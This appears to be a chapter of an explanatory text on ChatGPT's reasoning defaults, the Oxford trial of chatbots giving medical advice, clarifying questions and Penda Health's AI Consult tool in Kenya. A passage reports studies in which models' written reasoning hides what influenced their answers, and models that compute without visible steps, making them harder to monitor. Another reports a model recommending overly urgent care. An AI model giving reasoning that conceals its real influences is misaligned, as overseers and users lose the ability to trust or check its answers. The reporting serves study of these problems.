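The rise among free users is good evidence of how much a default matters, because they could already request reasoning before August and hardly any did. The Plus figure is harder to interpret because OpenAI also raised subscribers' limits on reasoning that week, and many people were presumably trying out the new model. Both figures count people who used reasoning at least once in a day, so the share of messages that used it could have been much smaller. Altman also didn't publish any measure of whether these people got better answers.

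In September 2025, OpenAI also began testing the router as a way to move sensitive or emotional conversations to a reasoning model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch applied to one message at a time. He also said ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked, but most people would not have known there was a switch to ask about.

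### The rollback

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription, to reasoning. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, unless they selected Thinking from a menu in the message box. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give the reason as "to maximize choice". This explanation is weak because free users could already choose reasoning, and the change only removed the automatic option.

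The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, gives more persuasive reasons. A person familiar with the decision said that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. The Decoder adds that sending more queries to expensive models cost OpenAI money. OpenAI told WIRED that feedback from free and Go users showed that they preferred the standard chat, and that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved.

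The claim about daily use comes from one unnamed source, but it is consistent with OpenAI's later decision to shorten the standard thinking time for paying users too. The company made that change in January 2026, saying people preferred faster responses.

If the reports are right, the rollback shows that many people disliked the wait, but not whether their answers had improved. Someone who gives up after 90 seconds never sees the better answer, and someone who accepts a quick wrong answer may never learn it was wrong, yet both look like a preference for speed in daily usage data. The Decoder argues that OpenAI should have taught users that slower answers are often better. Slower answers are better for the tenant's question but not for the synonym, and free users were probably right to resent waiting for answers that were no better.

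With the rollback, OpenAI also stopped routing distressed users on those plans to reasoning models. It justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant now did better on the company's safety tests.

### Who chooses now

OpenAI has adjusted the defaults repeatedly since the launch of GPT-5:

| Date | Change in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| September 17, 2025 | A new "Standard" thinking time replaces the longer "Extended" as the default for Plus |
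| December 11, 2025 | Automatic switching to reasoning ends for Free and Go |
| January 10, 2026 | OpenAI shortens Standard, and also shortens Extended by mistake |
| February 3–4, 2026 | OpenAI shortens Standard again and restores Extended |
| August 6, 2026 | Plus and Pro get a slider for thinking, and OpenAI announces a "Think" button for Free and Go |
| September 14, 2026 | Automatic switching ends for Plus and Pro |

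The January mistake resembles the Claude Code episode a few weeks later. For 25 days, people who had selected Extended got less reasoning than before under the same label. They could have noticed worse answers, but the menu would not have shown why.

By late 2026, automatic reasoning remained mainly as a setting for business customers, though OpenAI still made switches for safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists Instant, Medium and High for Plus subscribers, with higher levels on more expensive plans. Free and Go users get a small, fast model called Luna, and the Think button makes the same model reason for longer. The old phrase no longer works as a switch, and OpenAI warns that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" on Plus and Pro does not change the thinking level. The fast model may still write out some steps in its answer, as text-davinci-002 did in 2022.

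According to ifanr's *ChatGPT即将到来的大更新，为何让老用户集体破防* (2026), advanced reasoning on the Plus, Pro and Business plans also shares a limited usage allowance with OpenAI's Work and Codex agents from December 2026, while Instant chat is unaffected. People who use an agent heavily may therefore have a reason to save reasoning for questions that seem to need it. They would then have to judge which questions those are, which the router was supposed to do for them.

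OpenAI's rivals have tended to offer quick answers and step-by-step reasoning in the same model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, could either answer at once or reason first, depending on a setting. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could adjust how much it reasoned to suit each request, within an effort level that was high by default for developers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also reasoned at a high level by default when developers used it through the API. Developers pay for the reasoning tokens they use, while the company pays for those of free chat users, so it is not surprising that the defaults differ between the two groups.

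A product can also make the wait less annoying. Since October 2026, GPT-6 in ChatGPT has been able to start answering while it is still reasoning and add findings later. In the formula above, this lowers the penalty for each minute of waiting, so reasoning becomes worthwhile for more questions. However, people may stop reading before the later findings appear.

### What the sevenfold figure measures

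In January 2026, between the two rollbacks, OpenAI published the comparison mentioned earlier, in which Plus subscribers at the 95th percentile used seven times as much "thinking" as the median subscriber. The unit is reasoning tokens per monthly active user. A person's total is

T = n × q × r,

where n is the number of messages, q is the share of them that trigger reasoning, and r is the average number of reasoning tokens when that happens.

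The user controls n, and OpenAI helps determine q and r. Plus subscribers still had the router in January, so q depended on the router's decisions as well as the user's choices and the difficulty of the questions. Thinking-time settings affect r. The almost threefold gap per message reflects q and r together. It could arise, for example, if 10% of a typical user's messages and 30% of a heavy user's triggered reasoning, with equally long chains.

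A ratio between users also stays the same when a change affects everyone in the same proportion. If OpenAI halved r for all subscribers, the heavy users would still be seven times ahead, although everyone would be getting less reasoning. The figure therefore measures how unevenly people use what the product offers, and would be a poor guide to whether it offers enough.

OpenAI argued that its comparison understated the overhang. The comparison left out the more expensive Pro plan, and OpenAI's own employees averaged 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus subscriber, and more than five times as many per message. But employees of an AI company have unusually technical work and presumably no subscription to pay for, so few other people would benefit from copying them. A more telling statistic is that 14% of active users on the Enterprise plan had never used reasoning. Some of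 them may never have needed it, but that seems unlikely to be true of them all.

### Seeing and correcting the reasoning

A slow answer gives the user time to intervene. In November 2025, OpenAI began letting people interrupt long requests without losing progress. In its example, someone researching bookshelves remembers that the wall is 72 inches wide and that they can't drill into it. They add this while the model is working, and it adjusts its search.

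GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, went further and could show a plan before doing most of the work. A speaker who asks for help with Taylor's toast might see that the plan covers Taylor's career year by year, and ask for stories from the golf course instead. This narrows what *Interactive AI Alignment* calls the process gulf. It also helps with envisioning, because many people find it easier to object to a plan than to write one from scratch. OpenAI expected the feature to bring answers closer to what users needed with fewer follow-up messages, but its release notes include no measurements.

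A little independent evidence comes from *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang et al., 2025), which presents Hippo, a prototype that displays a chain of thought as a tree whose branches users can edit. In a 16-person study, participants could quickly spot and stop reasoning that was going wrong, and steer the model towards answers that suited them. With so few participants, the study is weak evidence of how much answers would improve for people in general, or of how many people would bother to read the tree.

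Ordinary users usually see less of a model's reasoning than Hippo's users did. When OpenAI released o1, it hid the raw chain of thought and showed a model-written summary instead. One of its stated reasons was competitive advantage, since rivals could have trained their own models on the full text. A summary is quicker to read, but it can leave out a wrong assumption that the user would have recognised.

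### An incomplete account

Even the full chain may not reveal why a model gave its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) rearranged the examples in a multiple-choice prompt so that the correct answer was always "(A)". GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose "(A)" more often, even when it was wrong. In another test, the user's prompt suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 points. The models' explanations almost never mentioned either influence and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong option.

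Models trained to reason do somewhat better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints about the answer to questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both experiments planted the influence deliberately, so the rates may differ for everyday questions, where nobody knows what the model should have disclosed.

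The written steps don't necessarily contain all of the model's computation either. Wei's row of dots did not help PaLM, but Pfau and colleagues (2024) trained small models to solve certain artificial problems with meaningless dots in place of written steps. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

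Gaps in the displayed reasoning matter less when a user is steering the model than when they are deciding whether to trust its answer. The person with the 72-inch wall adds a fact that the model lacked, which helps whether or not the displayed reasoning is complete. But reasoning that looks careful is not enough to justify believing the answer. The pastry sum is a safer case because anyone can multiply 12 by 15, and the four lines are a valid argument for 32 however the model arrived at it. Users can rarely check a chain of thought about a medical symptom or a legal dispute so easily.

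## Chatbots and medical symptoms: the Oxford trial

Someone with a worrying symptom may not know which details a chatbot needs, and usually can't check its answer. Yet more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026). *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in February, reports a randomised trial of how much such conversations help. The researchers, most of them at Oxford, also tested the models without users to estimate where good advice was getting lost.

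### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. They revised each one until they all agreed on the right course of action. The scenarios included irrelevant details because real patients also have to work out what matters. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

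The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, took part between August and October 2024. Each played the patient in up to two scenarios. They chose which of five options they needed, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Their answer on conditions counted as correct if at least one matched the doctors' list.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ (which searched the internet before answering) or no chatbot. People in the three chatbot groups could ask as many questions as they liked. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group supplied 600 answers.

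The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models. They had preregistered the human trial but added these tests afterwards to help explain its results.

### From the model's answer to the patient's

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
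| Participant's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they had the whole scenario, and about 69% of the time when they had only what a participant told them, a drop of 26 points. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition at least 34 points less often than the models' responses did. So when a model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant went on to name one at most about half the time.

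Participants did little better than chance at picking the right conditions from the models' suggestions. The models' responses included an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were on the list.

The scoring may exaggerate the losses somewhat, because some of the drop could come from shorter lists rather than missing information. One match was enough, so longer lists were more likely to succeed, and a model that had the full scenario may have listed more conditions than it did in conversation.

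The gap between the models and the participants was smaller for the course of action than for the diagnosis, because the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time. Participants chose correctly in about 43% of cases, compared with 20% for random guessing, and the gap between Llama 3 and the people using it was not statistically significant. The course of action is arguably more important than the diagnosis, since a patient who gets to hospital in time does not need to have guessed what is wrong. People in all four groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

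### Worse than a search engine?

The paper's abstract describes chatbot users as "no better than the control group" on both questions. That is accurate for the course of action, where the groups did not differ significantly. But the control group was significantly better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of success. If about a third of chatbot users' answers included a relevant condition, a little under half of the control group's did.

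In a summary on their website, Bean and colleagues err in the other direction, writing that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". The trial found no such advantage in deciding what to do.

People who had used GPT-4o were nevertheless more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

Robert Wachter, a doctor at UC San Francisco, told Riddle that a chatbot's advice is much better than nothing, and better than a second cousin's. The trial does not contradict this, because its control group had the NHS website. A chatbot might look better where people have no free and reliable source in their own language.

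### Thirty conversations

To see what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One who did not, playing a patient with gallstones, told Command R+ about severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came, and the model suggested indigestion.

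The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to be user error. If that figure comes from the 16 incomplete first messages, it is misleading, because not all of those messages led to mistakes and they are unrelated to the larger loss that came after the model answered. The sample was also only 30 conversations, so the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

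The models made their own mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. In two others, it focused almost entirely on a minor phrase, such as "Saudi Arabia". A model gave one participant part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number, although everyone in the trial lived in the UK. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest. One seems to have withheld a symptom to test the model's answer.

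In the most widely reported example, two people had the same scenario, in which a student at the cinema suddenly gets a severe headache. Both told GPT-4o about the headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The first called it "a terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room. The second called it "the worst headache ever", added that it had come on suddenly and asked what to do. GPT-4o told this person to go to the emergency room. The scenario described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, so following the first answer could have been fatal.

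The word "suddenly" was an important difference between the two messages, which Bean and colleagues present as very similar messages that got opposite advice. A sudden and extremely severe headache is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, so GPT-4o was right to take the word seriously. It was wrong to reassure the first person without asking how the headache had started, which a doctor would have asked. One pair of conversations also cannot show that the word changed the advice, since GPT-4o might have answered either message differently if it had been sent again. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior researcher, says in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the reason for the change is unknown.

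### Exam questions and simulated patients

Before releasing a medical chatbot, a company can test it cheaply with exam questions or with another model playing the patient. Bean and colleagues checked whether either test would have predicted their results.

The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark. Their scores were a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions on a topic correctly, but fewer than 20% of the participants using it succeeded in the matching scenario.

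An exam question supplies the relevant facts in medical language and lists the possible answers, so it skips both steps at which the participants lost information. The comparison between topics is rough, though, because some had very few questions (six on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage).

In the other test, the researchers replaced each participant with a *simulated user*, a model told to behave like a person. They gave GPT-4o a scenario, told it that it was a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three chatbots. They ran 300 of these conversations.

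| Correct answers | Models alone | Simulated patients | Human participants using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Course of action | 56.3% | 57.3% | about 43% |

The simulation reproduced some of the loss in naming conditions, but it was a poor guide to which scenarios people would fail on. For the course of action, people scored only 2 or 3 points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores were unrelated.

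Simulated patients were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one. People given the same scenario disagreed much more, which is not surprising, since GPT-4o played every simulated patient. It presumably still has its medical knowledge when told that it has none, which would help it mention the right symptoms and recognise a good suggestion.

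Mahdi argues in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that developers should test medical chatbots with diverse real users, much as drugs go through clinical trials. But trials with people are slow, and simulated users remain popular. *SIM-UT* (2026), for example, uses them to evaluate chatbots for medical triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care).

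### Would a newer model do better?

The three chatbots date from 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company's current models are significantly better at answering health questions, and gave data showing they are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with human participants and models from 2026, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

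Tests without users suggest that newer models are not always better at judging urgency. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 22 OpenAI models 45 descriptions of symptoms that real people had posted online. Each model had to choose between emergency care, a non-urgent appointment and self-care. The most accurate was o1-mini, from 2024, at 74%. The reasoning version of GPT-5.2, one of the newest, got 217 of 450 answers wrong, 216 of them by recommending more urgent care than needed. Excessive caution is usually the safer mistake, but it could send many people to a doctor unnecessarily. Only two of the descriptions were emergencies, too few to show much about whether the models miss them.

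Another objection is that the participants were not ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on AI and health at Stanford, made this point to the New York Times. Someone with a real headache may put more effort into describing it, and can answer questions that the written scenario does not cover. But the participants had a clear account of their symptoms, which a frightened patient does not have. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

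The trial also used general models behind a plain chat screen. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a product for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the product with 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. In 52% of its answers about emergencies, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

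That figure comes from only four written cases, each based on either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 mistakes. In a separate check with strokes and other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such mistakes in 128 answers.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that Ramaswamy and colleagues used an exam-style format, which forced the product to pick one of four letters and prevented it from asking questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect real users to get worse results because they leave things out. Both points could be right, because a chatbot with less information is likely to do worse unless it can ask for what is missing.

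### When details arrive one at a time

Bean told the New York Times that users should not have to write the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. But a model that gathers information over several messages must also use it properly.

Laban and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete instructions for tasks such as programming and mathematics into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than when the models got the full instruction at once. When the models got all the pieces in a single message, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so most of the drop came from spreading the instructions over several messages rather than from rewording them.

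Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's performance on its better runs fell by only about 15%, while the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. The models often attempted a full answer too early, guessed the missing details, and kept those guesses when later messages contradicted them. The two medical conversations that got worse as participants added details may be examples of this. A user who notices this can start a new conversation and put all the details in the first message.

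Developers can also train models to handle such conversations better. Ordinary preference tuning usually rewards a model for its next reply, so a complete answer based on a guess can score higher than a useful question. In *CollabLLM* (2025), Wu and colleagues simulated how a conversation might continue after each possible reply and rewarded the replies that led to better results in the end. The trained model performed 18.5% better on average than the comparison models on tasks that included writing documents and code. In a study with 201 people, the model raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

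### Which question is worth asking?

A chatbot could ask a patient dozens of questions, but most people would give up. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, therefore treat a question as something with a measurable value:

value of a question = expected quality of the best result after the answer − expected quality of the best result now.

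Suppose a model could write Taylor's retirement toast now and score 5 out of 10, or first ask the speaker what Taylor plans to do after retiring. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance the speaker mentions golf, which would raise the score to 8, and a 50% chance the speaker doesn't know, which would leave it at 5. The expected score after asking is 6.5, so the question is worth 1.5 points. Asking whether the toast should last four minutes or five might be worth 0.1. The model has to estimate these values before it knows the answers.

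Pranav M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to make such choices when people ask for an image. They started with very detailed descriptions of photographs, removed one to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the model asked. The reward was the share of removed details that appeared in the model's final description.

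When the models could ask one question per missing detail, the untrained model recovered 28% of those details and the trained model recovered 78%. When they couldn't ask any questions, each recovered about 14%, so training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.

The researchers then tested both versions with 76 people, who tried to recreate a photograph and could stop answering questions whenever they liked.

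| Average per image | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

Similarity is the cosine measure used in the DALL-E copying experiment, but computed with a different network. The gain compares the final image with one made from the person's first request. The trained model nearly doubled the gain while asking fewer questions, though both the questions and people's answers were longer. The gain was also small in absolute terms, and nobody asked the participants whether they liked the final images more.

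This result complicates the Oxford trial's conclusion about simulated users, because they were useful for training a model that then helped real people, even though they did not predict how those people would behave. In simulation, training led the model to ask more questions if it could choose when to stop, but real people answered fewer. A version trained with simulated users who lost patience did no better with impatient simulated users than the version trained with patient ones. Simulation may be good enough to teach a model a skill even if it is not good enough to certify a product.

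### Questions about health

Clarifying questions about copying a photograph are easy to answer because the person can look at the picture. A patient may not know whether a mole has changed or what medicine a parent is taking, but can easily answer many other important medical questions when asked, such as whether a headache came on suddenly.

In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres and colleagues at Google (2025) built Wayfinding AI, a chatbot that asks for context before it gives a full answer. In a randomised, blinded study, people with their own health questions rated it as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary chatbot. Across the paper's four studies, with 163 participants in total, people valued such questions even when they had to wait several turns for an answer. However, these findings are based on ratings, and the GPT-4o users in the Oxford trial also thought well of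 a tool that had not improved their decisions.

Google has also tested a chatbot that takes medical histories from real patients at a clinic. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors watched every conversation. They stepped in to correct or expand on up to six, but saw no safety problem serious enough to stop any of them. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients were better off. They also had doctors watching, unlike someone using a chatbot alone at home.

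Better questions would mainly address the first of the two losses in the Oxford trial. Suppose they worked perfectly, and the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations instead of 69%. If participants still used a correct suggestion only half the time, about 48% of their final answers would include a relevant condition, which is roughly what the control group achieved with a search engine.

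This estimate could be too pessimistic, because people might make better use of the suggestions after a better conversation. Still, a chatbot that asks the right questions also has to make its conclusion easy to notice. It could start with one clear recommendation about where to go and how soon, then list the possible conditions. Bean and colleagues did not test this format, and it would help only when the recommendation was right, which for these models was little more than half the time.

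## A checker inside the medical record: Penda Health in Kenya

Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model tool called AI Consult to look for mistakes and gaps in patients' electronic records. Its users are clinicians, and it reads what they type into the record, so nobody has to write a prompt. This avoids much of the difficulty faced by participants in the Oxford trial, who had to describe symptoms to a chatbot and judge its answer without medical training.

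Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. One clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, NPR report on Michigan Public, 2026).

A model might well help, judging by a study of written cases in Rwanda that *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* cites. Leading models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than local clinicians on a five-point scale. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) argues that models are now good enough and that the remaining problem is the *model-implementation gap*, the difference between what models can do and how people use them in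 practice. This is close to what OpenAI later called the capability overhang. Penda is a useful test of this idea because it changed the interface and trained its staff but kept using versions of the same model, GPT-4o, and because researchers followed up the patients.

### A button that clinicians had to press

In the first version, introduced in February 2024, the clinician clicked a button in the record and chose a type of feedback, such as a full consultation or a short summary. The model's reply appeared in a text box.

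Clinicians were slow to adopt the tool. According to *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, they used it in 4% of visits at first, 47% eight months later, and 21.7% over the whole period. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, put adoption at about 60% of visits, presumably at a later date. That is respectable for an optional tool, but a check that clinicians have to request is a poor safety check, because those who have missed something usually don't know it and have no particular reason to ask for help.

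Clinicians who asked for the model's advice often made no changes either. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from mid-2024 in which clinicians had pressed the button. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but in 62% the clinician changed nothing in the notes. In about a quarter of the visits, the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the model.

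The reviewers also found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of the replies. Clinicians followed at least part of it in 58% of those cases, but acted on only 22% of the advice that would have reduced a risk. This comparison probably makes clinicians look worse than they were. When Agweyu and colleagues rechecked the most serious cases, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a mistake already in the notes. A clinician could "follow" such advice by doing nothing, while following helpful advice meant changing the plan.

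Other errors came from unfamiliarity with local practice. The model expanded "FGC", which Penda's clinicians use for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Staff told researchers that replies poorly suited to their clinics made them trust the tool less.

### Green, yellow and red

The second version, introduced in January 2025, needs no button. It runs whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of five parts of the record (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication) and moves on. The software sends GPT-4o the record so far, without the patient's name, along with standing instructions. These describe Penda's clinics, summarise Kenyan guidelines and give examples of problems of each severity. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

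- Green appears as a tick and means the model found no problem.
- Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on, though they can still keep their original decision.

In an example OpenAI published, a clinician had diagnosed a vomiting patient with bacterial tonsillitis. The record also contained a blood test that indicated anaemia, with a haemoglobin level of 9.9 g/dL and unusually small red blood cells, but the diagnosis did not mention it. AI Consult flagged the omission, suggested looking for a cause such as iron deficiency or chronic disease, and recommended adding anaemia to the treatment plan. The clinician then added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. The published notes list no new iron tests and don't show whether the patient was treated for the anaemia.

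The clue was already in the record, so the main design problem was when and how to raise it. Penda first tried running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and it was awkward to change it. In another early design, acknowledging one red alert triggered a new check of notes the clinician was still writing, which produced another red alert. Penda also had to make the tool more lenient about incomplete medical histories because it was interrupting too often. Clinicians needed the green tick too, because without it they waited in case a warning was coming.

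Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models because advice is of little use after a clinician has made a decision. The tool still slowed down when many clinics used it at once, so Penda rewrote the software to bring the average response time below three seconds.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their table add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main part of the study, which began on March 1, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

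These are relative reductions. The paper also reports one fewer treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or about 7 per 100. Together, the two figures imply that the reviewing doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. For diagnosis, the rates were about 35% and 29%. These judgments were somewhat subjective, as two doctors reading the same notes agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether there was an error.

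The biggest improvement, 32%, was in history-taking. But a doctor reading only the notes can't tell whether the clinician forgot to ask a question or forgot to write down the answer. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, typically 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study, so part of the gain may be better record-keeping. They also spent longer on each visit, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

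OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and chose the doctors on the panel. Seventeen of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings make it harder for these ties to distort the main result, but it was still important for an independent group to repeat the test.

### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

To see whether clinicians acted on red alerts, Penda tracked how many visits they "left in red", meaning that the last check of at least one part of the record still came back red. The software also checked the notes of clinicians who didn't have the tool, without showing them the results, so Penda could calculate the same figure for both groups.

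At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts resolved hardly more problems than those who couldn't. Some clinicians did not realise how serious a red alert was, and others wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine. In the first weeks, the software also failed to display some alerts. An infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died during that period. AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

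In March, Penda began what OpenAI calls *active deployment*. Experienced colleagues explained the tool and discussed real cases in which a red alert had led to better care. Managers coached clinicians individually and praised those who used the tool well. Each clinician also learned their own left-in-red rate and their decile among their peers, which surprised many of them. The rate fell to about 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed near 40% among the rest.

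Most types of error also fell further during this period:

| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (not significant) | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% (not significant) | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues take the larger effects as evidence that coaching works. Coaching probably helped, but Penda did not randomly assign it. During the first month, Penda was also speeding up the software and adjusting its thresholds, and clinicians were getting used to the software. The two periods' uncertainty ranges overlap, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

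The left-in-red rate is weak as a target because a clinician can clear a red alert by examining the patient again or just by adding a sentence to the notes, and a ranking rewards both. The panel found treatment errors in 68% of visits where treatment stayed red and 34% of those where it ended green, but this link between colour and errors may weaken once clinicians are trying to improve their score.

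Clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool. In the AI group, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record came back red on its first check fell from 45% to 35%, while the share in the other group did not fall.

### Did patients do better?

Patients in the 2025 study reported no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere, presumably because they were satisfied to have been given medicine.

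A stronger test, a trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics, began on April 22, 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, reports the results. The researchers randomised the officers rather than the patients (a *cluster-randomised* design), because what an officer learned from the tool with one patient could affect how they treated the next. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice, but had no part in designing or analysing the trial. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool.

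Research assistants called the patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided whether the treatment had failed. Failure included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Neither the callers nor the panel knew which officers had AI Consult.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, the estimated odds of failure were lower with it after adjustment (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

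### Why the two results disagree

The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures. From the raw counts, the odds ratio is

(102 / 4,591) ÷ (94 / 4,560) = 1.08.

The adjusted ratio comes from a statistical model that, in simplified form, is

log(odds of failure) = a + b × tool + clinic effect + officer effect,

where "tool" is 1 for officers with AI Consult and 0 for the others. The odds ratio is e^b. It estimates the difference the tool makes after allowing for the fact that some clinics and some officers have more failures than others.

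That allowance matters because the two groups worked in different places. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 8.6% of the control group. For the Pipeline clinic it was the other way round, with 1.9% and 13%. If failures are more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the AI group's overall rate will be higher even if the tool helps everywhere. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

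| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 25 of 500 (5.0%) |
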